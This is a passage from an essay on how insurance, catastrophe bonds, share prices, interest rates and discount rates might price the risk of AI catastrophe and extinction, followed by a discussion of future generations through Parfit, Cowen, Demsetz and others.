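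If the trigger is an AI disaster that does at least $10bn of damage, the price gives a rough idea of how likely investors think one is. Investors who wanted only to break even would accept $12m for a 12% chance of losing $100m. Real investors want more than that. If q is the yearly chance of losing everything and m is the extra reward they demand, as a multiple of the expected loss, then

payment = q + m × q, so q = payment / (1 + m)

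with the payment expressed as a share of the money at risk. AI Frontiers reports that m has usually been between 2 and 5 for existing catastrophe bonds:

| Extra reward investors demand (m) | Yearly chance of disaster implied by a 12% payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 2% |

The same price can therefore reflect a 2% or a 4% chance, depending on how nervous investors are. They might be especially nervous about AI because an AI disaster, unlike most hurricanes, would probably hurt technology shares, so buyers would lose money on the bond and on their other investments at the same time. Changes in the price might be more informative than its level. If the payment jumped from 12% to 20% after the release of a new model, that would show that something had worried investors.

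AI Frontiers also proposes tying each developer's payment to an independent safety rating, so that safer developers would pay less. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds can do much to price the risk. Investors know far less about a model than its developer does, and somebody would have to do the same expensive inspections that an insurer needs. AI Frontiers suggests that a lack of buyers for a bond would be a sign that the risk is higher than people assumed, but it could just as easily mean that investors did not understand the contract.

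Even the amounts proposed so far are small. In an AI Frontiers example, five developers each pay $10m a year, which would support $350m to $500m of cover. A full $10bn of cover, at a 12% annual payment, would cost $1.2bn a year. The largest developers could afford that between them, since Anthropic's revenue alone is many times as much, but it would be harder to find investors willing to risk losing $10bn.

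The price of insurance against extinction would be close to zero whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in five. An investor who sold this cover would keep his money in every future he survived, so he should accept almost any payment. A developer would pay nothing for compensation that nobody could receive. A bond that pays after $10bn of damage does not solve this problem either, because it pays the same $100m whether the damage is $10bn or $10tn, so its price does not reflect how far the damage might exceed $10bn.

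### Estimating losses that have never happened

Insurers, governments and bond buyers would all need an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would cost. Past experience is little help. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that people tend to assume the worst thing that can happen is the worst thing they have seen, and that nobody has even listed what could go wrong with frontier AI.

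They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible disasters and a separate group of insurance experts estimate the odds and cost of each. The groups would repeat the exercise regularly, and officials would combine the results. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to imagine a bomb spreading radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing north-east, and to report what they would owe for damaged property, lost business and injured workers.

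Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula for total losses up to time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters by time t, and each Z is the cost of one disaster. The average loss per year is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average cost of a disaster. If there have been no AI catastrophes yet, an analyst who looks only at the record will estimate an average loss of zero.

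Suppose the writers imagine two disasters. In the first, a flaw in a popular model shuts down payment systems. The insurance experts estimate that this has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $20bn. In the second, somebody uses a model to start an epidemic, which they estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and would cost $500bn. The expected losses are $100m and $500m a year, so the total is $600m instead of zero.

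That total is surely closer to the truth than zero, but most of it comes from one guess, the probability of the epidemic. If the risk is really 1 in 10,000, the total falls to $150m, and if it is 1 in 100, the total rises to $5.1bn. More detail about the payment systems would not correct an error in that guess. The estimates rest on the insurance experts' judgement, and for an event without precedent there may be nothing to check it against for decades.

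Detailed stories can also mislead, because people often find a story more believable when it has more detail, although each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. This is a good reason to keep the writers and the insurance experts apart, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend. They also think that working through a story step by step can calm exaggerated fears, since an expert may notice that a disaster requires five unlikely things to happen in a row.

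Their method cannot include disasters that nobody has imagined, though repeating the exercise gives some idea of how many there might be. If participants still come up with new and expensive disasters at the tenth meeting, the list is probably far from complete.

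## Do share prices and interest rates reflect the risk?

Investors also estimate the dangers of AI, intentionally or not, when they buy shares in an AI developer or lend money for 30 years. Market prices combine the opinions of many people who lose money if they are wrong. If those prices already reflected the risk of catastrophe, nobody would need to rely on one panel's guess about an epidemic.

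Anthropic's flotation looks like a good test of whether share prices reflect the risk, because the company described that risk to investors before they bought. Its prospectus of 26 October 2026 had 335 pages, 93 of them about risk factors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that these included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI without enough safeguards. SpaceX listed its risks in 38 pages out of more than 250. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and that they rose by as much as 34% when trading opened the next day before closing at just over $97.

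Investors could have believed every word of the warning and still paid $97. The prospectus mostly treats disasters as things that could hurt Anthropic's business, because its purpose is to tell shareholders how they could lose money. Anthropic warns, for example, that a serious accident with a rival's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring in strict new rules.

### What a share price leaves out

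A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Harm to outsiders therefore lowers the share price only if investors expect it to reduce those profits, for example through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

Suppose a developer has 10 billion shares, which would be worth $1tn in total if nothing went wrong. There is a 1% chance of a disaster, after which courts would make the company pay for as much of the harm as it could afford.

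| Harm to outsiders | What shareholders keep after the disaster | Share price today |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1tn | $100.00 |
| $500bn | $500bn | $99.50 |
| $1tn | Nothing | $99.00 |
| $5tn | Nothing | $99.00 |

The share price is $99 whether outsiders would lose $1tn or $5tn in a disaster. It does depend on the chance of disaster, and would fall to $95 if that chance were 5%. But a share price can also rise when the danger increases. If this company had carried no risk before making the release in the first section's example, which earns $20bn and brings a 1% chance of ruin, its shares would rise from $100 to about $101.

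Nobody could work out the chance of disaster from Anthropic's share price of $97, because the price depends on guesses about decades of profits. It moved by 17% in one day, a larger change than a 10% chance of total ruin would cause. On the same day, the main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows because of worries about the outlook for AI. The prices alone didn't show how much of that worry was about profits and how much was about safety.

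The value of a company's bonds depends more directly than that of its shares on whether it survives, because lenders do not share in its success. Before the flotation, Anthropic's riskier debt was paying about 8.5% a year and had a credit rating just below investment grade. These figures do not isolate the risk from AI, because a company can go bankrupt for many ordinary reasons. As thezvi points out, a company's shares and bonds would also do equally badly if everyone died.

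High share prices for AI companies could partly reflect investors' fear of AI. A translator who expects AI to take her job might buy shares in AI companies because they would do well if she lost her work. She would be willing to pay more for them than their expected profits alone would justify. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this effect, and in the model the shares are especially expensive because investors cannot buy into privately owned AI companies. Chen used AI to generate the paper, and its argument is theoretical rather than a measurement. Still, it is a good reason not to treat expensive AI shares as proof that investors feel safe.

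### The bet nobody can collect

Market prices tend to be accurate because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. A short seller, for instance, borrows a share in an AI developer, sells it for $97 and hopes to buy it back for less. If an accident bankrupts the developer and the shares become worthless, she makes $97. Investors who expect such an accident therefore push the price down before it happens.

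This mechanism fails for extinction risk. The short seller makes nothing if everyone dies, and she loses $53 if nobody dies and the shares rise to $150. Her belief that extinction is likely therefore gives her no financial reason to short the shares, and it has no effect on the price unless she can act on it in some other way.

Prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the same problem. A contract that paid $1 if humanity died out before 2050 would cost almost nothing, just as the extinction insurance in the previous section would.

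Survivable disasters cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, and an even chance that the exchange and the banks would still work afterwards. A contract that pays $1 after the disaster is then worth at most five cents, although it should trade at ten to match the probability. Prediction markets could therefore be quite useful for an AI accident that does $100bn of damage, but they would understate the probability of a disaster more as its severity increased.

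A pessimist who expects extinction can still profit if other people become frightened before it happens. If she had shorted Anthropic's shares and a series of alarming accidents halved their price, she could take her profit and spend it. But other people may become frightened too late or not at all. She also cannot build a reputation for being right, because until extinction happens, her record is the same whether her forecast is correct or mistaken.

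### Why expected extinction should raise interest rates

Loans avoid part of this problem because the borrower gets the money first. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists who made this argument on a forum in January 2023, give the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If she borrows $10 without interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be alive to repay it. She therefore expects to gain from borrowing at any interest rate below 100%. Anyone who shares her belief will also be reluctant to lend below that rate, since they could spend the money now.

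The same reasoning works for small risks. Someone who would normally lend at 2% a year but sees a 1% yearly chance of extinction needs a rate of 1.02 / 0.99 − 1, or about 3%, which is about one percentage point higher.

Expected prosperity has the same effect. A student who is sure she will be a rich surgeon has little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to her later. If the whole country expected to become rich, people would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise until enough of them were willing to lend.

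Both effects come from one equation. People are content with how much they save when

u′(c₀) = (1 − δ)(1 + r) · u′(c₁) / (1 + ρ)

The left side is the extra wellbeing from spending a dollar this year, when consumption is c₀. The right side is the extra wellbeing from spending it next year, when consumption is c₁, after earning interest at the rate r. People discount this by the chance of extinction, δ, and by ordinary impatience, ρ. If consumption grows at the rate g, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer, the equation comes to roughly

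r ≈ ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting inflation. With the economists' own values of 1% for ρ and 1 for θ, the results are:

| Expected growth per year | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 3% |
| 2% | 1% | 4% |
| 3% | None | 4% |
| 30% | None | 31% |

They chose 30% because some forecasters think AI that could do all human work might make the economy grow that fast. Real interest rates in the study's data had never gone above 5%.

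The equation also helps to explain why share prices are hard to read. Faster growth means higher profits, but higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today. If θ is 2, an investment that pays $1 next year and grows with the economy is worth about $33 when growth is 2% and only $20 when growth is 4%. (The 2023 paper by the same economists states the condition for this the wrong way round, although its example is right.)

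### How well the theory fits the evidence

There is fairly good evidence that real interest rates are higher when people expect faster growth. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used bonds whose payments rise with inflation to observe real rates directly. When professional forecasters expected one percentage point more growth a year, real rates were about 0.6 points higher. The difference was only about 0.2 points in a larger sample that included many poorer countries, where they had to estimate inflation expectations and the risk of default. Expected growth accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in real rates in the first sample and about 1% in the second.

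There is no comparable evidence on extinction, because nobody knows how the true risk has changed over time. The economists instead use evidence from people who learn something about their own chances of survival. When a new AIDS treatment increased life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

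These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they do not expect to see. They may understate the effect, because a dying parent may keep saving for her children, whereas extinction would leave nobody to inherit. Research on fear of nuclear war comes closest to a direct test, but the economists' two accounts of it conflict. Their forum post says that people who feared nuclear war saved less, while the 2023 paper says that greater fear went with more saving.

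To find out what investors believed about AI, they calculated how much the 30-year real interest rate should rise under different forecasts. They assumed that "transformative" AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise economic growth to 30% a year.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
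| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, lower than the 2.8% that Chow and colleagues' model predicted without transformative AI. They concluded that investors firmly rejected the idea of transformative AI within ten years and did not think it very likely even within 30 to 50.

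If investors were instead wrong, other people could profit by betting on higher rates, and the economists estimated the possible gain at about $1tn. If rates rise by three percentage points, a bond portfolio with an average duration of four years loses about 12% of its value. On $17tn of American government bonds, that is about $2tn, slightly more than half of it from bonds with over ten years to run. The economists acknowledge that this bet also fails if extinction comes before other investors change their minds, but they think that would require both a very sudden AI takeover and unusually slow investors.

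Long-term real rates have risen since then. The US 30-year rate was roughly 2.5% for much of 2025, about a percentage point higher. In the economists' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would cause a rise of that size, but heavy government borrowing or changes in central bank policy might do the same. Halperin himself did not seem to think that investors had come to share Silicon Valley's growth expectations. According to the summary of Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, he discussed why those expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

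The argument from interest rates is stronger against imminent transformation than against the risks most researchers have in mind. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 700 a year, would add only 0.14 percentage points to the interest rate. During 2022 the 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points, which the economists themselves attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. Investors could therefore agree with the more pessimistic half of AI researchers without a detectable effect on bond yields.

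### Bond yields when new models come out

One way around this problem is to look at changes in rates over a few weeks, when little else should consistently affect them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They measured the yields on American government bonds, the yearly return from holding a bond until it is repaid.

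If AI model releases made investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, bond yields should have risen. They fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall often began before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

To check whether this was a coincidence, the economists repeated the calculation 5,000 times with dates picked at random from the same years. After adjusting for having tested many kinds of bond, they found that a movement as large as the real one would arise by chance about 4% of the time in the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it. In a period twice as long, the figure was about 13%, which is not very convincing.

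The pattern was clearer when they divided the releases by how forecasts moved. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved towards an earlier arrival of general AI around the time of 17 releases and towards a later one around the time of the other 13. Yields fell substantially around the 17 releases that seemed to be good news about progress, and did not change significantly around the rest. The share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several developers use, showed no lasting pattern around either group.

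It is much harder to say what investors had learned. In the simple theory, a fall in yields means people expect less growth or consider an extreme outcome less likely. In an earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi showed that the extreme outcome could be "doom", in which everyone dies, or "bliss", in which everyone has all they could want. An extra dollar is useless in either case, so both outcomes have the same effect on bond prices. Chow and colleagues' model has a similar weakness. When they raised the chance that transformative AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

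Andrews and Farboodi tested whether extreme outcomes could be the whole explanation by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that are repaid on the same date. Neither kind is worth anything after extinction, so a change in the chance of extinction should alter both prices in the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to protected ones around the releases, so at least part of the movement must have had another cause, such as lower expected inflation.

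The size of the change is another problem for the simple theory. If beliefs about extreme outcomes explained all of it, the average release would have cut the yearly probability investors assigned to those outcomes by 0.098 percentage points, and 30 releases would have cut it by 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 2.9% a year, which should have pushed the real interest rate well above its level of 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find their estimates surprisingly large and suggest looking for other explanations.

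Yields may have fallen around the releases because the people who buy bonds are not the people who gain from AI. Another possible explanation is that AI makes rich people richer and they save much of the money, partly in bonds. A third is that faster growth would help the American government pay its debts, but the price of insurance against an American default did not change much around the releases. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that yields fell around releases of models that developers kept on their own computers, but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. The rise could reflect a belief among investors that downloadable models are more dangerous, or that they will spread the gains more widely.

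### Could AI make people save more?

The theory assumes that a dollar will be less useful in a rich future. Nicholas Decker disputes this in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Growth can bring better goods as well as more of the same ones, and better goods make money more useful. For example, a man with an incurable disease cannot buy a cure today at any price, but if he expects AI to produce one in ten years, he has a good reason to save.

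Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could lower interest rates, but point out that a risk of extinction would still raise them. These effects can cancel out, so interest rates might hardly move if people became more hopeful about new medicines and more afraid of extinction at the same time.

Fear of a disaster that people expect to survive, such as an epidemic, tends to lower interest rates, because people save for hard times by buying safe bonds. Investors who expect extinction won't want those bonds, which tends to raise rates. If both dangers increased, the two effects could leave interest rates unchanged.

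Interest rates also depend on who would own the AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over all human work and households receive the income from it in proportion to the capital they own when it arrives. Households therefore compete to own as much capital as possible beforehand. A household that lends money gives up part of its claim on that income, so it demands a high interest rate. One-year rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition, even though the model includes no risk of extinction.

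Maresca has since reached the opposite result with a different model. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. Investors also demand an extra return of over 20 percentage points for holding shares, instead of 6. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI in this model can shift wealth towards people who own risky investments. Those who set the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more.

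Very high real interest rates would still be important evidence, because they would need an explanation. But rates near their usual level are consistent with several quite different beliefs about AI, including some frightening ones.

### Investors who own the whole market

Some investors own shares in the companies that an AI developer could harm, so they would bear part of that harm even if prices do not reflect it. A large index fund, for example, holds a small part of nearly every listed company. If a developer's model shut down banks and airlines, the fund would lose money on those shares too. Some people therefore argue that diversified investors have a reason to restrain a reckless company.

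The table uses the release from the first section, which had a 1% chance of ruining a $1tn developer and doing $5tn of harm to outsiders. It gives expected values for investors as a group and ignores any compensation paid to other companies.

| | They own only the developer | They own every company, and $2tn of the harm falls on the others | They own every company, and $500bn of the harm falls on the others |
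|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn |
| Expected loss on the developer | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Expected loss on other companies | None | $20bn | $5bn |
| Balance | +$10bn | −$10bn | +$5bn |

In the middle column, owners of the whole market would want to stop the release, which is an improvement on the first column. In the last column they would support it, although the expected harm to outsiders is still $50bn. They would oppose it once the harm to other listed companies reached $1tn. They would also count some benefits that the developer ignores, so if the other companies gained $15bn from using the new model, the balance in the middle column would become positive again.

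Diversified owners could be especially useful in a race. In Tan's model, a player may deploy a system to avoid coming second, even if it expects to lose by doing so. An investor who owned both players would not care which won, and would much prefer that neither deployed. But no investor owns every competitor. OpenAI does not plan to sell shares to the public until 2027, and investors cannot buy a stake in the Chinese government. Competition authorities might also object if shareholders told rival companies to slow down together, even for a good reason.

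Investors who want to restrain a company may also be unable to. Anthropic's other shareholders cannot outvote its founders, and an index fund cannot easily threaten to sell, because it has to hold the companies in its index. Refusing to provide more money would have little effect for a while, since Anthropic had about $131bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and then raised roughly $81bn in the flotation. Its computing bills are so large that it may eventually need more money, and new investors or lenders could then set conditions.

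The more basic limitation is that owning every company does not give a fund a stake in everybody's welfare. A fund loses money when a disaster reduces profits, and that loss may have little to do with how many people the disaster kills. American share prices rose over the course of 2020, even though Covid-19 killed more than 300,000 Americans that year. The estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16tn includes lost lives and poor health, which do not appear in any company's accounts.

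The people with savings in these funds care about their own lives and their families, and some might want their fund managers to consider more than profit. But richer people own most shares, and many people own none. If an epidemic killed a Bangladeshi farmer who had no pension and bought little from listed companies, the value of the world's stock markets would barely change. An investor who plans to sell in 20 years also has no financial reason to consider people born after that, unless the next buyer will consider them.

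## How do people not yet born count when they cannot trade, vote or sue?

A woman who will be born in 2150 cannot now buy shares in an AI developer, refuse to use its products, insure herself against its mistakes, sign a contract with it or sue it. Leigh adds, in the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, that the woman cannot pay anyone to protect her either, so no market shows what humanity's survival would be worth to her. Her interests affect today's decisions only if someone alive now cares about them.

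Many people care about future generations, and some save for grandchildren they have not met. That works well for a house or a college fund, because it goes to the family that paid for it. But a couple who gave $10,000 to AI safety research would protect everybody's descendants, and their own would get only a tiny share of the benefit.

### What future people might buy

Ball and Mankiw (2007), in *Intergenerational Risk Sharing in the Spirit of Arrow, Debreu, and Rawls*, modeled some of the missing trades. In their model, each generation saves when young and lives on the proceeds when old. The return depends partly on luck, and people can share that risk only with others alive at the same time.

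Suppose savings of $100,000 normally grow to $200,000 over a working life, but one generation faces an even chance of $250,000 or $150,000. If it could have traded with later generations beforehand, Ball and Mankiw's formulas imply that it would get about $221,000 or $172,000. Later generations would get about $229,000 or $178,000 instead of a certain $200,000, taking on some risk in return for a slightly higher average.

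Governments can imitate this trade to some extent. Ball and Mankiw suggest a public pension fund that holds shares and adjusts pensions to the returns. A government could also borrow to pay for AI safety and leave the people it protects to repay part of the debt, although they would have no say in the decision.

However, the model assumes that every generation will be born. Traders in its imaginary market already know when they will live, so they have no reason to buy protection against never being born.

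### The farmer who keeps up the soil

Market prices can reflect effects beyond a single lifetime when somebody owns an asset that lasts. Suppose a farm earns $10,000 a year indefinitely and investors want a 5% return, which makes it worth $200,000. A farmer about to retire could make an extra $50,000 in his last season by exhausting the soil, but if that halved all later earnings, the farm would sell for $100,000 less. He therefore looks after the soil, even if he doesn't care about the people it will later feed. The buyer will have the same reason to look after it, because she will eventually sell the farm too, perhaps to somebody who is not yet born.

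Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, called such an owner a "broker" between the present and the future. His main example is hunting in eastern Canada. When the Montagnais around Quebec hunted mainly for food, anybody could hunt anywhere, and overhunting was a minor problem. After European traders began to buy furs, hunters killed many more animals, and no hunter had much reason to spare a beaver that somebody else would kill the next day. By the early eighteenth century, families were marking off their own hunting grounds. On the Labrador Peninsula, some families hunted a different quarter of their land each year and kept the middle as a reserve.

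Likewise, an AI developer's shares are worth more if it will still have customers in 2060, so even an owner who plans to sell next year loses money if the company does something that will ruin its business later.

But ownership protects only what somebody owns. Demsetz himself points out that a landowner who builds a dam has no direct reason to consider how it affects the water on his neighbour's land. The two can bargain over it, but Demsetz thought bargaining could fail when the harm falls on very many people, as factory smoke does. Like the hunting grounds before anyone divided them, humanity's survival benefits everyone and has no owner.

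Prices also give little weight to the distant future. At a 5% return, harvests more than a century from now account for only about $1,500 of the farm's $200,000 price.

The biggest omission is whether future people will exist. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity will die out in 50 years. The harvests after that date account for about $17,400 of the farm's price, so the danger lowers the price by $174. If all the world's assets were worth $500tn and fell by the same proportion, their owners would lose about $440bn. Together, they would gain by spending less than that to remove the danger. But the farmer cannot remove it for $174, and he would prefer that others pay.

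The $440bn also measures only what future people would have paid for farms, houses and shares. The figure would be the same whether extinction prevented eight billion lives or 80 billion, as long as those people would have paid the same total. Owners therefore have a reason to provide what later buyers will want, but only a weak reason to make sure those buyers exist.

### How much less should later benefits count?

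The 5% return made a large difference to those sums. Governments use discount rates too, when they decide whether a benefit in the distant future is worth paying for now. Economists usually build the rate from the equation that the previous section used to explain interest rates. It is known as the Ramsey formula, after Frank Ramsey, who worked on saving in the 1920s:

r = ρ + θg + δ

As before, θg discounts later dollars because growth will have made people richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The impatience term, ρ, also called pure time preference, makes wellbeing count for less with each year of delay, merely because it comes later. If ρ is 1%, θ is 2, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the discount rate is 5%.

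*Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves, 2017) surveys the debate over these terms. Economists mostly choose a discount rate either from market prices or from ethical principles, according to *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021). Market prices are a poor guide to how much people in 2526 should count, because everyone who lends or borrows in today's markets is alive today.

This is how many lives today would count as much as eight billion lives in the future:

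| Yearly discount rate | Eight billion lives in 100 years | Eight billion lives in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61 million | 0.2 |
| 3% | 416 million | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 3 billion | 55 million |
| 0.1% | 7.2 billion | 4.9 billion |

A government that discounted future lives at 5% a year would let eight billion people die in 2526 rather than lose one person now. Leigh applies the same rate to the past and finds that Christopher Columbus would count for more than everyone alive today.

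Much of the absurdity comes from discounting lives at a rate meant for money. Growth accounts for four of the five percentage points in the example above. An extra $100 would do less for a millionaire in 2526 than for a farm labourer now, which is a good reason to discount the $100 but not the millionaire's life. He would also pay far more than the labourer to stay alive, and in the simplest version of the theory this exactly cancels the growth part of the discount rate, leaving only ρ and δ to apply to lives.

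The growth argument would reverse if an AI catastrophe left its survivors poorer than people are today, because an extra dollar would be worth more to them than to us. If θ is 2 and consumption shrinks by 1% a year, θg is minus 2%, so this part of the formula gives help for the survivors more weight the later it comes.

### Cowen and Parfit against pure time preference

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit asked how much weight people should give to remote effects such as deaths from escaped radiation. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), he and the economist Tyler Cowen imagine someone who has just turned 21 and learns that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Even at a pure time preference of 1% a year, a death 2,000 years away counts for less than a four-hundred-millionth of a death now, so discounting might well justify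 the dessert, a conclusion few people would accept.

Cowen and Parfit agree that some later benefits should count for less, but they object to treating time itself as the reason. If future people will be richer, a government can adjust for that directly, and if a prediction is uncertain, it can use the probability. Neither consideration reduces an event's importance by the same percentage every year.

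They similarly argue that investment returns can compensate future people for harm we do to them only if somebody actually invests the money and money can repair the harm. A dollar invested at 5% would grow to about $39bn in 500 years, but even that could not compensate a person who has died or one who was never born.

A more worrying objection is that, without pure time preference, the present generation might have to give up almost everything for the huge number of people still to come. Cowen and Parfit reply that there may be a limit to how much any generation has to sacrifice. They think people who believe in such a limit should say so instead of pretending that suffering matters less if it happens later.

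Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, says that moral philosophers broadly agree that pure time preference should be zero, but suggests that they may have neglected special ties between people. A father may reasonably care more about his daughter than about a descendant 20 generations away. Parfit, however, argued that such ties do not excuse grave harm. A government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but it may not hold a nuclear test in the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. This seems right, and it matters for AI because a developer that releases a dangerous model risks harming future people, rather than merely declining to help them.

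The chance that nobody will be alive is a better reason to discount. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, used 0.1% a year for this, which amounts to nearly a 10% chance of extinction in a century. But a policy on AI might change this rate. If better safety permanently cut the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, humanity's expected survival would double from about 1,000 years to about 2,000. Discounting the policy's benefit at a fixed 0.1% would leave out this gain.

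### Is anything lost if future people never live?

A discount rate determines how much a future person's life counts, assuming that person will exist. People also disagree about whether it is bad if future people never exist.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's people with one that kills everyone. In a world of eight billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. If only those deaths matter, the second war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought it was many times worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed.

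That judgement fits the total view, on which the outcome with more total wellbeing is better. The total can rise because people live better or because more people live. On this view, extinction is an enormous loss if future lives would have been good.

But the total view also implies that a world of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a world of fewer people who live very well, and few people like that implication. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of one trillion, so their world is better on this view. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he never found a theory that avoided it without other serious problems.

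Animals complicate the sum further. Leigh cites estimates that vertebrates capable of feeling outnumber people by between 1,000 and 100,000 to one, and an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish. If so, total welfare on Earth could already be negative. Human survival might then matter mainly because people could one day reduce that suffering, though they could also increase it.

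On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the idea its best-known form in 1973, when he said he was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive, but the people who would have come later lose nothing because they never exist.

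Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value, and mentions that people talk about being good ancestors and dream about their great-great-grandchildren. These attitudes are weaker evidence for the value of additional lives than they seem, because a person can want whoever is alive in 2200 to have a good life without caring whether there are four billion or eight billion of them.

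Nearly everybody thinks it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer, and the obvious reason is the suffering in that child's life. This makes it hard to explain why, on person-affecting views, the happiness in another possible child's life is no reason to create that child.

### Can people be wronged by a choice they owe their lives to?

Even without causing extinction, AI could harm the future by leaving people badly off, for example under a government that uses AI to watch everybody and cannot be removed. There would then be victims to point to, but Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* that it is surprisingly difficult to say what they could complain about.

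If your parents had conceived a few months later, the child would have grown from a different egg and sperm, and you would never have existed. Large political decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive is someone who would not have existed otherwise. Parfit asked how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented the railway.

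One of his examples is a community that chooses a cheap energy policy and buries its nuclear waste. People live somewhat better for a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases the radiation and kills thousands of people, whose lives had still been worth living. If the community had chosen the safer policy, different people would have met and had children, and the victims would never have been born. The policy therefore did not make them worse off than they would otherwise have been, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem.

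The same could be true of a country that rushes to deploy AI, grows rich for a few decades and leaves a badly governed world to the people of 2300. Even if a court could hear those people's case, it would normally ask how much better off they would have been without the AI developer's conduct, and the developer could answer that without it they would not have existed.

Parfit did not think this made such choices acceptable. He proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. By this principle, the energy policy can be worse even if it made no particular person worse off. But the principle does not cover choices that change how many people live, and extinction is the extreme case of such a choice.

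Other philosophers reply that somebody can be wronged without being made worse off. In 1986, James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. In the same way, people born near the buried waste might have a right not to be poisoned, even if they would never have been born without the policy that put it there.

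These views differ more about extinction than about a bad future:

| View | A risk that would prevent future lives | A risk that would leave future people worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Adds the loss of all their wellbeing, which may outweigh everything else | Bad in proportion to the wellbeing lost |
| Strict person-affecting view | Bad only for people who exist anyway | Bad only for people who would exist either way, who become rare after a few generations |
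| Parfit's same-number principle | Gives no answer | Bad, if the number of people is the same |
| Rights of future people | No rights violated, because nobody exists to hold them | Can wrong people even if their lives are worth living |

Most people will probably find it easier to be neutral about a future without people than about one in which people are miserable. Someone who rejects the total view can still object strongly to AI that leaves humanity permanently oppressed. The AI Impacts surveys combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question, so we cannot separate the two in their figures.

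### Does the far future outweigh everything else?

If the total view is right and later wellbeing counts as much as present wellbeing, the far future can outweigh every other consideration. About 100 billion people have lived so far, and Leigh cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for each of them. On those figures, cutting the chance of extinction by one part in a trillion would be worth a hundred million billion lives.

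The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward*. He points out that people who worry about extinction usually think the risk is high, and that if it stays high, humanity probably has a short future to lose. His argument does not depend on discounting or on a person-affecting view.

In his simplest model, each century of human life is worth v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

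(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r

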